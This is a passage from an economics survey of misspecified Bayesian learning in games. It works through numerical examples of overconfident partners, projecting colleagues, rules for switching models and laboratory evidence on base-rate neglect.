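The loss from partner 1's mistake is only 0.05 while partner 2's effort is fixed, but 0.91 when both partners make the mistake and react to each other. If they start with the correct estimate of θ and an effort of 1, the results lead them to lower their estimate to 0.8 and their efforts to 0.67. Output then falls further, and they cut their efforts again, to 0.58.

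### When one player's effort corrects the other's learning

Partner 1 has to explain why one unit of ability seems to be missing. When both partners work hard, ability is a small part of the total, so a slightly lower θ accounts for the shortfall. When partner 2 works less, ability is a larger part of the total, and partner 1's estimate of θ has to fall further. Ba and Gindin call this influence of one player's effort on another's inference an informational externality.

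In this game the externality is positive, which in Ba and Gindin's terms means that the two efforts encourage each other and move a player's estimate in the same direction. Overconfident players then make each other's learning worse. With negative externalities, each player's overconfidence makes the other's estimate more accurate. Ba and Gindin prove that efforts converge to equilibrium in both cases, provided that both players are overconfident and the equilibrium is unique. If the externalities are mixed, efforts and beliefs might cycle.

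One of their examples of a negative externality has two venture capital firms that invest in the same industry. A firm that invests e while its rival invests e′ earns, on average,

e × φ − e × e′ + ability − e²

where φ stands for the industry's prospects. Suppose that φ is really 3 and both firms have an ability of 1. With correct beliefs each would invest 1 and earn 2. Now suppose that each firm thinks its own ability is 1.2 and is sure that φ lies between 2 and 4. It explains its disappointing results by estimating φ at 3 − 0.2/e. Its best investment is (φ − e′)/2, which is φ/3 when both invest the same. In the only equilibrium, each firm invests 0.928 and estimates φ at 2.785.

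If the rival's investment were fixed at 1, an overconfident firm would invest 0.887 and estimate φ at 2.775. Because the rival is cautious, the firm invests more than this, which makes its estimate slightly more accurate.

When both firms are overconfident, each earns 2.06, more than the 2 it would earn with correct beliefs. Each firm's investment lowers the other's return, so both gain when pessimism about the industry makes them hold back. But each firm gains only from its rival's overconfidence. If only one firm is overconfident, it earns 1.91 and its rival earns 2.16.

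Ba and Gindin show in general that mild overconfidence raises both players' payoffs if it moves each player's effort in the direction that helps the other. A player's own small mistake barely lowers their payoff, because payoffs are nearly flat around the best choice, but a change in the other's effort affects that payoff in proportion to the size of the change. Whether effort moves the right way depends on the game. Players who work harder to make up for a poor project would help each other by being overconfident. Overconfidence lowers the two partners' efforts and leaves them worse off, and they would gain from underconfidence instead. If both believed that their ability was 0.5, they would each work at 1.25 and earn 3.49.

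The firms also see each other's profits. Each believes the industry is poor, so it infers that its rival must have an ability of 1.2 to do so well. Each firm therefore comes to share its rival's inflated view of the rival's own ability, although it began with an open mind.

### Partners who can't see each other's effort

Colleagues often see only what they have produced together, so they have to infer each other's effort, which requires a view of what the other believes. Murooka and Yamamoto (2021) built a framework for this in *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players*. Two players see a shared result that depends on their efforts, on an unknown parameter θ that they learn about, and on a second parameter, such as ability, about which each has a fixed opinion.

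A player can be wrong about the second parameter itself, about the other player's opinion of it, or both. Murooka and Yamamoto focus on players who each believe that the other shares their opinion. Each player then best-responds to an imagined partner who thinks as they do, so a steady state has to specify four efforts, the two that the players actually make and the two that they imagine their partners making.

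For example, suppose that output is

θ × (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + ability) + noise

where the true θ and the true ability are both 1 and effort x costs x². The minus sign means that the partners' efforts partly replace each other. Partner 1 knows the ability, but partner 2 is certain that it is 2.

| Situation | Partner 1's effort | Partner 2's effort | Partner 1's payoff | Partner 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
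| Neither is wrong | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Partner 2 is overconfident and both know how the other sees the project | 0.41 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| Partner 2 is overconfident and each thinks the other shares their view | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.38 | 1.43 |

In the second row, partner 2 becomes pessimistic about θ and works less, and partner 1 knows this and makes up for some of it. Partner 2 therefore earns more by being overconfident, and partner 1 earns less. In the third row, partner 1 assumes that partner 2 works equally hard. Output is lower than partner 1 expects, so partner 1 concludes that θ is 0.96 and works less too. Both partners earn less than they would without the mistake. Partner 1 judges the partners' ability correctly but learns the wrong θ because of a wrong view of partner 2.

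A rival's awareness of a firm's mistake doesn't always matter this much. Murooka and Yamamoto find that when two similar firms choose how much to produce and one slightly overestimates demand, the direction of every effect is the same whether or not the rival knows. The direction depends on which feature of demand the firm misjudges. A firm that overestimates how much customers will pay for the first units attributes low prices to a steep demand curve and produces too little, which benefits its rival. A firm that wrongly thinks the curve is flat produces too much, and its rival produces less.

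They also use the framework to suggest how teachers pass on prejudice. A teacher who underrates girls' ability in mathematics puts less effort into teaching them, so a girl in the class gets worse results than the same work would produce with normal teaching. If she doesn't realise that the teacher is making less effort, she concludes that girls are less able, even though she started with no prejudice.

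### Small disagreements that grow

In the examples so far, a small error leads to a small mistake in the long run. Murooka and Yamamoto (2025), in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, show that this is not true in some games when players project their views onto each other.

People's tendency to project their own beliefs onto others is well documented, and psychologists call it the false-consensus effect. Murooka and Yamamoto cite an experiment in which most subjects didn't notice, or underestimated, other people's overconfidence.

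Their main example has two colleagues who choose how much to shirk, x₁ and x₂. Each receives the shared output plus a private benefit from shirking of x − x²/2. The output is

ability − θ × (x₁ + x₂) + noise

so θ is now the harm that shirking does. The colleagues are sure that it lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and it is really 0.8. The best amount of shirking is one minus the expected value of θ.

Suppose the ability is 1, colleague 1 currently believes θ is 0.79, and colleague 2 believes it is 0.81. Colleague 1 shirks 0.21, assumes colleague 2 does the same, and expects an output of 1 − 0.79 × 0.42 = 0.668. Colleague 2 shirks 0.19 and expects 1 − 0.81 × 0.38 = 0.692. The true average is 1 − 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.680. This is more than colleague 1 expected, so they decide shirking does less harm than they thought. It is less than colleague 2 expected, so they decide shirking does more harm. The value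 of θ that would explain the average output is 0.762 for colleague 1 and 0.842 for colleague 2. These values differ by 0.08, while the colleagues' original beliefs differed by 0.02.

Beliefs move only part of the way towards the new data because they also reflect the older record. Even so, a small gap grows roughly with the cube of the number of rounds, so the gap becomes about eight times as large each time the record doubles in length.

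If both colleagues have the same model and the same starting belief, they draw the same conclusion from every result, and they learn the true θ if their shared view of the ability is correct. If colleague 2 overrates the ability even slightly, the same result moves their beliefs by different amounts. There is still a steady state close to the truth. With an overestimate of 0.01, for example, the beliefs there are about 0.82 and 0.81. But the probability that the colleagues' beliefs converge to it is zero, however small the overestimate. Instead, one colleague ends up believing that θ is 0.7 and the other that it is 0.9.

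At that point, for example, colleague 1 shirks 0.3 and colleague 2 shirks 0.1. Colleague 1 expects an average output of 0.58 and colleague 2 expects about 0.82, while the true average is still 0.68. These errors are small next to the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, but a long record would make them obvious. Murooka and Yamamoto doubt that people would hold such beliefs forever. They regard the beliefs' movement away from the truth, rather than its end point, as the main finding.

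Whether this happens depends on how a player's belief affects the output they expect. Raising θ by 0.01 directly lowers the expected output by 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. The player also expects both colleagues to shirk less, which raises the expected output by 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The indirect effect works against the direct one and is four times as large, which is why the gap of 0.02 became 0.08. The general theorem requires the two effects to have opposite signs and the indirect one to be larger. The table's overconfident partner is not an example, because both partners work harder when they think better of the project, so the indirect effect adds to the direct one.

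Murooka and Yamamoto show that some contests meet the condition, as do competing firms whose cost per extra unit falls as they produce more. In these games, beliefs do not settle close to the truth even if players see the other's opinion as only slightly closer to their own than it is. In the example with the colleagues, this happens even if only one of them projects and the other understands everything. If both know each other's opinions, their beliefs do settle close to the truth, so the failure comes from a small error about the world and a small error about the other player together.

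### Beliefs about beliefs

To predict the other player's effort without seeing it, a player has to consider what the other believes about the project. That effort may also depend on what the other expects the first player to do, which depends on what the other thinks the first player believes, and so on without end.

The models above cut off this regress by assumption. In Ba and Gindin's model, each player knows the others' opinions of themselves. In Murooka and Yamamoto's, each player thinks that everybody shares their view of who believes what. As the table shows, which assumption is used can determine whether a player gains or loses from overconfidence. Analysts rarely have direct evidence about which assumption is right.

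Berk-Nash equilibrium does not require this choice when players can see one another's actions. Partner 1 would see partner 2's effort of 0.18 and respond with 0.41, without any theory of why partner 2 does so little. The result is the second row of the table, even if partner 1 knows nothing about overconfidence.

The drawback of this simplicity is that players never try to influence what others learn, even when they would gain by it. Suppose that the two venture capital firms have correct beliefs about φ and their abilities, and that firm 2 expects firm 1 to invest its average over the past ten years. Firm 1 knows this and hardly discounts the future. If firm 1 invests e every year, firm 2 eventually invests (3 − e)/2. Firm 1 therefore does best to invest 1.5, which makes firm 2 cut back to 0.75. Firm 1 earns 2.13 instead of 2, and firm 2 earns 1.56.

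Firm 2 predicts firm 1 perfectly and best-responds, and nothing changes from year to year. But this is neither a Nash nor a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because firm 1's best response to firm 2's investment of 0.75 is 1.125. Firm 1 gives up the short-term gain from switching to 1.125 so that firm 2 keeps expecting a large investment.

A player could also influence what others believe about the environment. If partner 2 in the effort game chose an effort of 2 instead of 1, an overconfident partner 1 would raise their estimate of θ from 0.78 to 0.87 and work harder. Partner 2 has no reason to consider this effect in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Ba and Gindin mention such manipulation as a subject for future research.

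Players have less reason to steer one another's expectations when records are long. If firm 2 averaged all past years instead of the last ten, each new investment would change its expectation less than the one before. If firm 1 discounted the future at all, steering would eventually cost it more than it earned, and its investment would drift back towards 1. Similarly, Murooka and Yamamoto report that, under some additional assumptions, patient players whose actions depend only on current beliefs behave in the long run like players who care only about the present. Berk-Nash equilibrium is therefore most reliable for players who learn from very long records or rarely meet the same opponent twice, and least reliable for a few rivals with short memories.

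## Why players might keep a wrong model

The long records that make Berk-Nash equilibrium most reliable also give players the best chance to notice that their model is wrong. The matcher in matching pennies who rules out frequencies of Heads below 0.6 loses every round, because the opponent always shows Tails. Suppose this matcher starts with equal weight on all frequencies from 0.6 to 1, then considers whether the opponent might be tossing a fair coin. The probability of t Tails in a row is 0.5ᵗ under the coin theory and, on average, 0.4ᵗ/(t + 1) under the matcher's own model. The record is therefore about 12 times as probable under the coin theory after four rounds, and about 102 times as probable after ten. The coin theory is also wrong, so the matcher can see that their model is bad without knowing the truth.

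Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge in their 2026 chapter that their framework takes the players' models as given, so no evidence can make a player give one up. They find this natural for a bias that people don't know they have, but less natural for people who know that their models are approximations. None of the several possible replies to this objection gives this matcher much reason to keep a wrong model.

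### Wrong models that pass the test

A wrong model may fit the data perfectly. The overconfident worker who has settled on an effort of 0.618 correctly predicts the whole distribution of output at that effort, so no other model can predict it better.

Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies a person who uses one model to choose actions and keeps a rival model in reserve. In each period the person computes a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the whole record under the rival divided by its probability under the current model. Each probability is an average over that model's parameters, weighted by the starting belief. The person switches models if the factor exceeds a threshold α > 1, and can switch back later by the same rule. Ba's main theorem is about models that can survive, meaning that for some starting belief there is a positive probability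 that the person eventually settles on the model permanently.

*A model can survive against every rival, including the true model, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that somebody who only ever used this model could settle into.*

If the model predicted badly for actions that the person keeps taking, the Bayes factor of the true model would grow without limit. To see why a good fit is enough, suppose that one parameter θ* predicts correctly for all the actions that the person takes. Each observation y multiplies the odds of the rival against θ* by Q′(y)/Q(y), where Q′ is the rival's prediction. The true average of this factor is

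Σ Q(y) × Q′(y)/Q(y) = Σ Q′(y) = 1

If odds start at 1 and never grow on average, the probability that they ever reach α is at most 1/α. If the person starts with weight w on θ*, the probability that they ever switch is at most 1/(wα), as long as they keep taking the same actions. With w = 0.9 and α = 10, the bound is about 11%.

Ba proves that if the starting belief is spread more widely, one can construct a rival that is certain to displace the model. In a later version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba writes that a simple wrong model held with conviction can be more robust than a complex correct one.

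In the example of the worker who either makes an effort or makes none, the theorem treats overconfidence and underconfidence differently. An overconfident worker values effort more the more often they make it, so at least one of the two habits, always making it or never making it, is self-confirming whatever effort costs. An underconfident worker values effort less the more often they make it. If they think their ability is 0.5 when it is 1, and effort costs 1.6, neither habit lasts. They make the effort one week in seven, and expect an average output of 0.8 in weeks without effort and 2.4 in weeks with it, when the true averages are 1 and 2. The odds in favour of the true model then grow about tenfold every 80 weeks. Underconfidence can survive at other costs, such as 1. Ba proves a more general version and suggests that learning itself may help explain why people are overconfident on average.

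By the same standard, the street vendors who see only each other's average behaviour could keep their model forever, since nothing they see contradicts it. Vendors with complete diaries would abandon theirs once somebody suggested the truth. So would novice bidders, if they treated their independence assumption as a theory of the auction and checked it against the pairs of past bids.

A player may keep a wrong model if they compare it only with models of the same form. A taxpayer who believes that tax is a fixed share of income, and who has found the best-fitting share, will never find another share that fits better, although a straight line with an intercept would. Comparing the model only with those that make similar predictions doesn't have this effect, because mixing in a little of the true model gives similar predictions and a better fit.

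The result also depends on how people compare models. *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (Ba, 2025) considers people who judge each model by its best-fitting parameter instead of averaging over its parameters. A rival model that contains every possible distribution can then fit chance patterns in the record, and it eventually overtakes even the true model, however high the threshold. Averaging prevents this because a model that contains every distribution gives little weight to any one of them.

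Even someone who compares models by the Bayes factor can replace a right model with a wrong one. In an example from the appendix, a person follows a left-leaning news outlet and correctly understands its slant, but is almost certain that most of the underlying news favours the left, when it is balanced. Suppose the outlet reports half of the news that favours the right as favouring the left. If the person expects 80% of the underlying news to favour the left, they expect 90% of the reports to do so, but only 75% do. The person then switches to a wrong model of the outlet that predicts 75%, and very probably keeps it for good.

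### Better fit and better choices

People may also copy whoever does well instead of testing models. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study single decision-makers in successive generations, each learning from the previous generation's records. A few people adopt a broader model, and models whose users earn more become more common. The broader model always fits the data at least as well, but its users don't always earn more.

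The taxpayer who models tax as a fixed share of income can illustrate both outcomes. With a cost of effort of x²/2, this taxpayer chooses an expected income of £48,000 and loses £800 a year compared with the best choice, £40,000. Suppose a few people instead fit a line with an intercept to the same records. They correctly estimate the marginal rate at £48,000 as 40% and cut their expected income to £36,000. They lose only £200 a year, so their model spreads.

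If effort costs only 0.2x², people who fit a fixed share expect an income of about £92,000, where the marginal rate is 77%. People who fit a line conclude that work hardly pays and cut their expected income to about £35,000, although £67,000 would be best. They end up about £2,800 a year worse off than people who fit a fixed share, so the line dies out even though it fits better.

Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that a self-confirming equilibrium resists every such mutation, because no model can explain its data better. If the current action is the only best response to every best-fitting parameter, the equilibrium also resists models that add only nearby parameters. Dropping a whole assumption, as the taxpayers with an intercept do, can overturn the equilibrium if the resulting action has a higher payoff. People with the new model can also overturn it without getting higher payoffs than the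 others, if they try a new action and everyone else learns from the results that it is better.

Fudenberg and Lanzani conclude that a closed group of similar people is more likely to keep a wrong model. If taxpayers instead differ in how much they dislike work, the records cover many incomes and show the shape of the tax schedule, so a better model is less likely to mislead them.

### When opponents react to the model

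Once learning is over, a single decision-maker can't earn more with a wrong model than with the correct one, unless missing data mislead the person with the correct model. In games, players sometimes can. In *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*, Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober compare a large group of residents, who share one model, with a few entrants who have another. Players meet at random, recognise which group their opponent belongs to, and best-respond to the belief in their model that best fits the data from all their matches. The residents' model is evolutionarily stable if they earn at least as much as the entrants in every equilibrium when entrants are rare enough. It is fragile if they earn less in every one.

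For example, suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their total output. If both have the correct model, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm is replaced by an entrant that believes each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5 and estimates the rest of the demand curve from past prices. The entrant produces 6, its rival recognises the entrant and cuts back to 3, and the entrant earns 18. The entrant estimates that profit per unit is 7.5 minus half the total output. At a total output of 9, this gives the true value of 3, so the wrong model fits the prices observed at that output as well as the correct one does.

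Once the wrong model has spread to nearly all firms, each produces 4.8 and earns 11.52 instead of 16. A firm with the correct model would earn only 10.24 among them, so the wrong model persists.

An entrant could do just as well in this market with a fixed wrong belief that makes an output of 6 look best whatever the rival does. Learning from data matters when players face different games and can't see directly which one they are in. He and Libgober give an example with two equally likely games, each lasting long enough for players to learn from it. Players choose strategy 1, 2 or 3 and either win a prize worth 1 or get nothing. Residents with the correct model both choose 2 in game A, where each wins 30% of the time, and both choose 3 in game B, where each wins 40%, so their average payoff is 0.35. The table gives an entrant's payoff from committing to each strategy when a resident best-responds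 to it.

| Entrant's strategy | Resident's reply in game A | Entrant's payoff in game A | Resident's reply in game B | Entrant's payoff in game B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.40 |

An entrant who uses the same strategy in both games averages at most 0.30. An entrant with a fixed belief could also respond differently to different opponents, but its average in its worst equilibrium is still at most 0.325.

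An entrant may be sure that the opponent's choice doesn't matter but have two theories of the chances of winning. In one, strategies 1, 2 and 3 win 10%, 30% and 20% of the time. In the other, they win 50%, 14% and 40% of the time. These are the payoffs in the table for games A and B. In game A, the entrant comes to believe the first theory, chooses 2 and wins 30% of the time. In game B, the entrant comes to believe the second, chooses 1 and wins 50% of the time, averaging 0.40 across the two games. The entrant would discover any mix-up from the data. An entrant who believed the second theory in game A would choose 1 and expect to win half the time, but would win only 10% of the time, exactly as the first theory predicts.

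More generally, He and Libgober prove that some model of this kind can invade whenever players would gain in at least one game by committing to a strategy in advance, provided the data distinguish the games. In the centipede game, analogy-based players can also invade a population of players with the correct model, and the two kinds of player can coexist.

Learning can also make a wrong model's success depend on how common it is. Suppose that two partners each invest 1 or 2 units. On average, the return per unit equals the total invested, and the second unit costs 5.5. Each partner earns 2 if both invest 1, and 2.5 if both invest 2. If only one invests 2, that partner earns 0.5 and the other earns 3. People with the correct model always invest 1. People with the wrong model believe that the return per unit is b times the total, minus 6, and estimate b. When they are rare, they mostly meet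 people who invest 1, so they estimate that b is 3, invest 2 and earn 0.5. When nearly everybody has the wrong model, they estimate that b is 2.5, and invest 2 with each other but 1 with anyone who has the correct model. They then earn 2.5, while people with the correct model earn 2.

These results explain why a wrong model might be common, but they don't give any individual a reason to believe it. They also require opponents to recognise the model. If players in a single game know how others behave but can't tell who holds which model, those with the correct model never earn less than the others. The matcher who expects too many Heads loses in every round because the opponent reacts to the mistake.

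### Do people drop wrong models when they see the data?

Laboratory evidence suggests that many people never make the comparison that Ba's test relies on. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, told 64 students that 15 of 100 projects were successes and that a test gave the right result for 80% of projects. The students then estimated the chance that a project with a positive test was a success. The correct answer is 0.12/0.29, or 41%, but 56% of the students ignored how rare successes were and said 80%, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. Fewer than 5% gave the correct answer.

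The students then faced the same problem for a total of 200 rounds. After each round they saw the test result and the true state of the project, and the screen kept a record of all past rounds. Their choices did not affect the data. The average answer fell from 64% to 54%, still 13 points too high. About a third of the students still gave answers within ten points of those that ignore the base rate. By then a typical student had seen 59 positive tests, enough evidence to favour 41% over 80% by more than a billion to one.

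A control group of 64 students received the same feedback but not the two figures, so they could not misuse them. Their average answer was 46% after 200 rounds. The students who had the figures therefore ended up further from the correct answer, mainly because some of them had ignored the base rate at the start. The rest did about as well as the control group.

Further experiments tested possible reasons. When the computer told people after the first round that their answer was wrong, their average answer after 200 rounds was 43%. When people could fix their answer for all remaining rounds, only half of those who knew the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds of feedback, compared with 94% of those who didn't. When the screen added up the results and showed how often success followed a positive test, the two groups ended at 44% and 41%. Esponda and colleagues estimate that confidence in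 the first answer and inattention to the feedback were about equally important.

People therefore kept a wrong model mostly because they saw no reason to check it, and most gave it up when something prompted them to. This supports equilibria in which the evidence against a model is hard to see, as in tables of past bids. It offers less support for the matcher's equilibrium, where each lost penny signals that something is wrong. The task was a decision problem, so it doesn't show how people revise their models of opponents who are learning too.

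Players can also correct their answers without correcting their model. In *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023), most subjects at first broke the rule that good news should raise one's estimate and bad news should lower it. Many learned the rule from feedback, but only half of those kept to it when the numbers in the problem changed.

### Players who hedge against being wrong

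Some people suspect that all their models are wrong but have nothing better. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies a single decision-maker who learns by Bayes' rule but chooses cautiously. For each of their models q, they value an action at

the minimum over all distributions p of [ Eₚ(payoff) + D(p, q)/λ ]

and then average these values using their belief. Here D(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p. The person imagines that the truth is worse than the model, but gives less weight to alternatives that are far from it. The number λ measures their concern. When λ is close to zero they maximise expected payoff as usual, and when it is very large they consider only the worst case. If the payoff is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the value is m − λv/2.

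In Lanzani's benchmark, a person's concern that their model is wrong, λ, is the average log-likelihood ratio between the best unrestricted explanation of the record and the person's own best model, divided by a constant c. If the person's actions settle, the result is a c-robust equilibrium. The person's belief puts all its weight on the best-fit set, as in Berk-Nash equilibrium, but the action is the best cautious response, with λ equal to the remaining divergence divided by c. People who attribute too much bad fit to chance end up in an ordinary Berk-Nash equilibrium, while people who blame the model too quickly end up preparing for the worst case.

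Lanzani proves that with a small enough c, the benchmark rule guarantees an average payoff close to that of the safest action. A Bayesian without this concern has no such guarantee. For example, the player who keeps betting against an opponent who reads their face earns only 0.43, when they could take 0.6 for certain.

A version of the tax problem shows how the long-run choices differ. A worker can earn 1 or 2 units of income, and earning 2 costs 0.4 in effort. The average tax rate is 25% on an income of 1 and 50% on an income of 2. After tax and effort, earning 1 leaves 0.75 and earning 2 leaves 0.6, so earning 1 is better. The worker believes that there is a single tax rate and that it varies randomly with a variance of 2, but the true variance is 1. When they earn 2, they estimate the rate at 50% and expect 0.5 from earning 1 and 0.6 from earning 2, so earning 2 is the Berk-Nash equilibrium.

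The misjudged variance leaves a divergence of 0.097, so λ is 0.097/c. Caution lowers the two values to 0.5 − λ and 0.6 − 4λ. The second falls by more because a higher income exposes the worker to more of the unexplained variation.

| Constant c | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Above 2.9 | The worker earns 2, as in Berk-Nash equilibrium |
| Between 0.83 and 2.9 | The worker settles on neither income |
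| Below 0.83 | The worker earns 1, the best choice |

In the middle range the worker switches to the lower income, sees a tax rate of 25%, and finds the higher income attractive again. Lanzani gives c = 10 as a value at which the worker avoids the higher income, but by the paper's formulas this value is too large to change the choice.

Caution can also make a mistake worse. A fully cursed buyer, who doesn't see that higher prices attract better items, may offer too little, and since not trading is the only safe choice, doubt lowers the offer further. Behaviour can also cycle. In one of Lanzani's examples, a central bank doesn't realise that aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under cautious policy its model fits well, so it becomes confident and turns aggressive. The model then fits badly, and the bank returns to caution.

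Field evidence gives this some support. Lanzani cites a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky in which about 40% of people held beliefs about income tax that matched a straight-line rule, but fewer acted on them. This is consistent with people not fully trusting their model, though they may have other reasons.

Hedging makes no difference when a wrong model fits perfectly. At an effort of 0.618, the overconfident worker's results match their model exactly, so their λ falls to zero and their effort stays too low. Hedging doesn't help the matcher either, although their model fits very badly. Heads and Tails carry the same possible loss, and the matcher's best-fitting model still gives Heads the better chance of winning. They go on showing Heads and losing, however large λ is.
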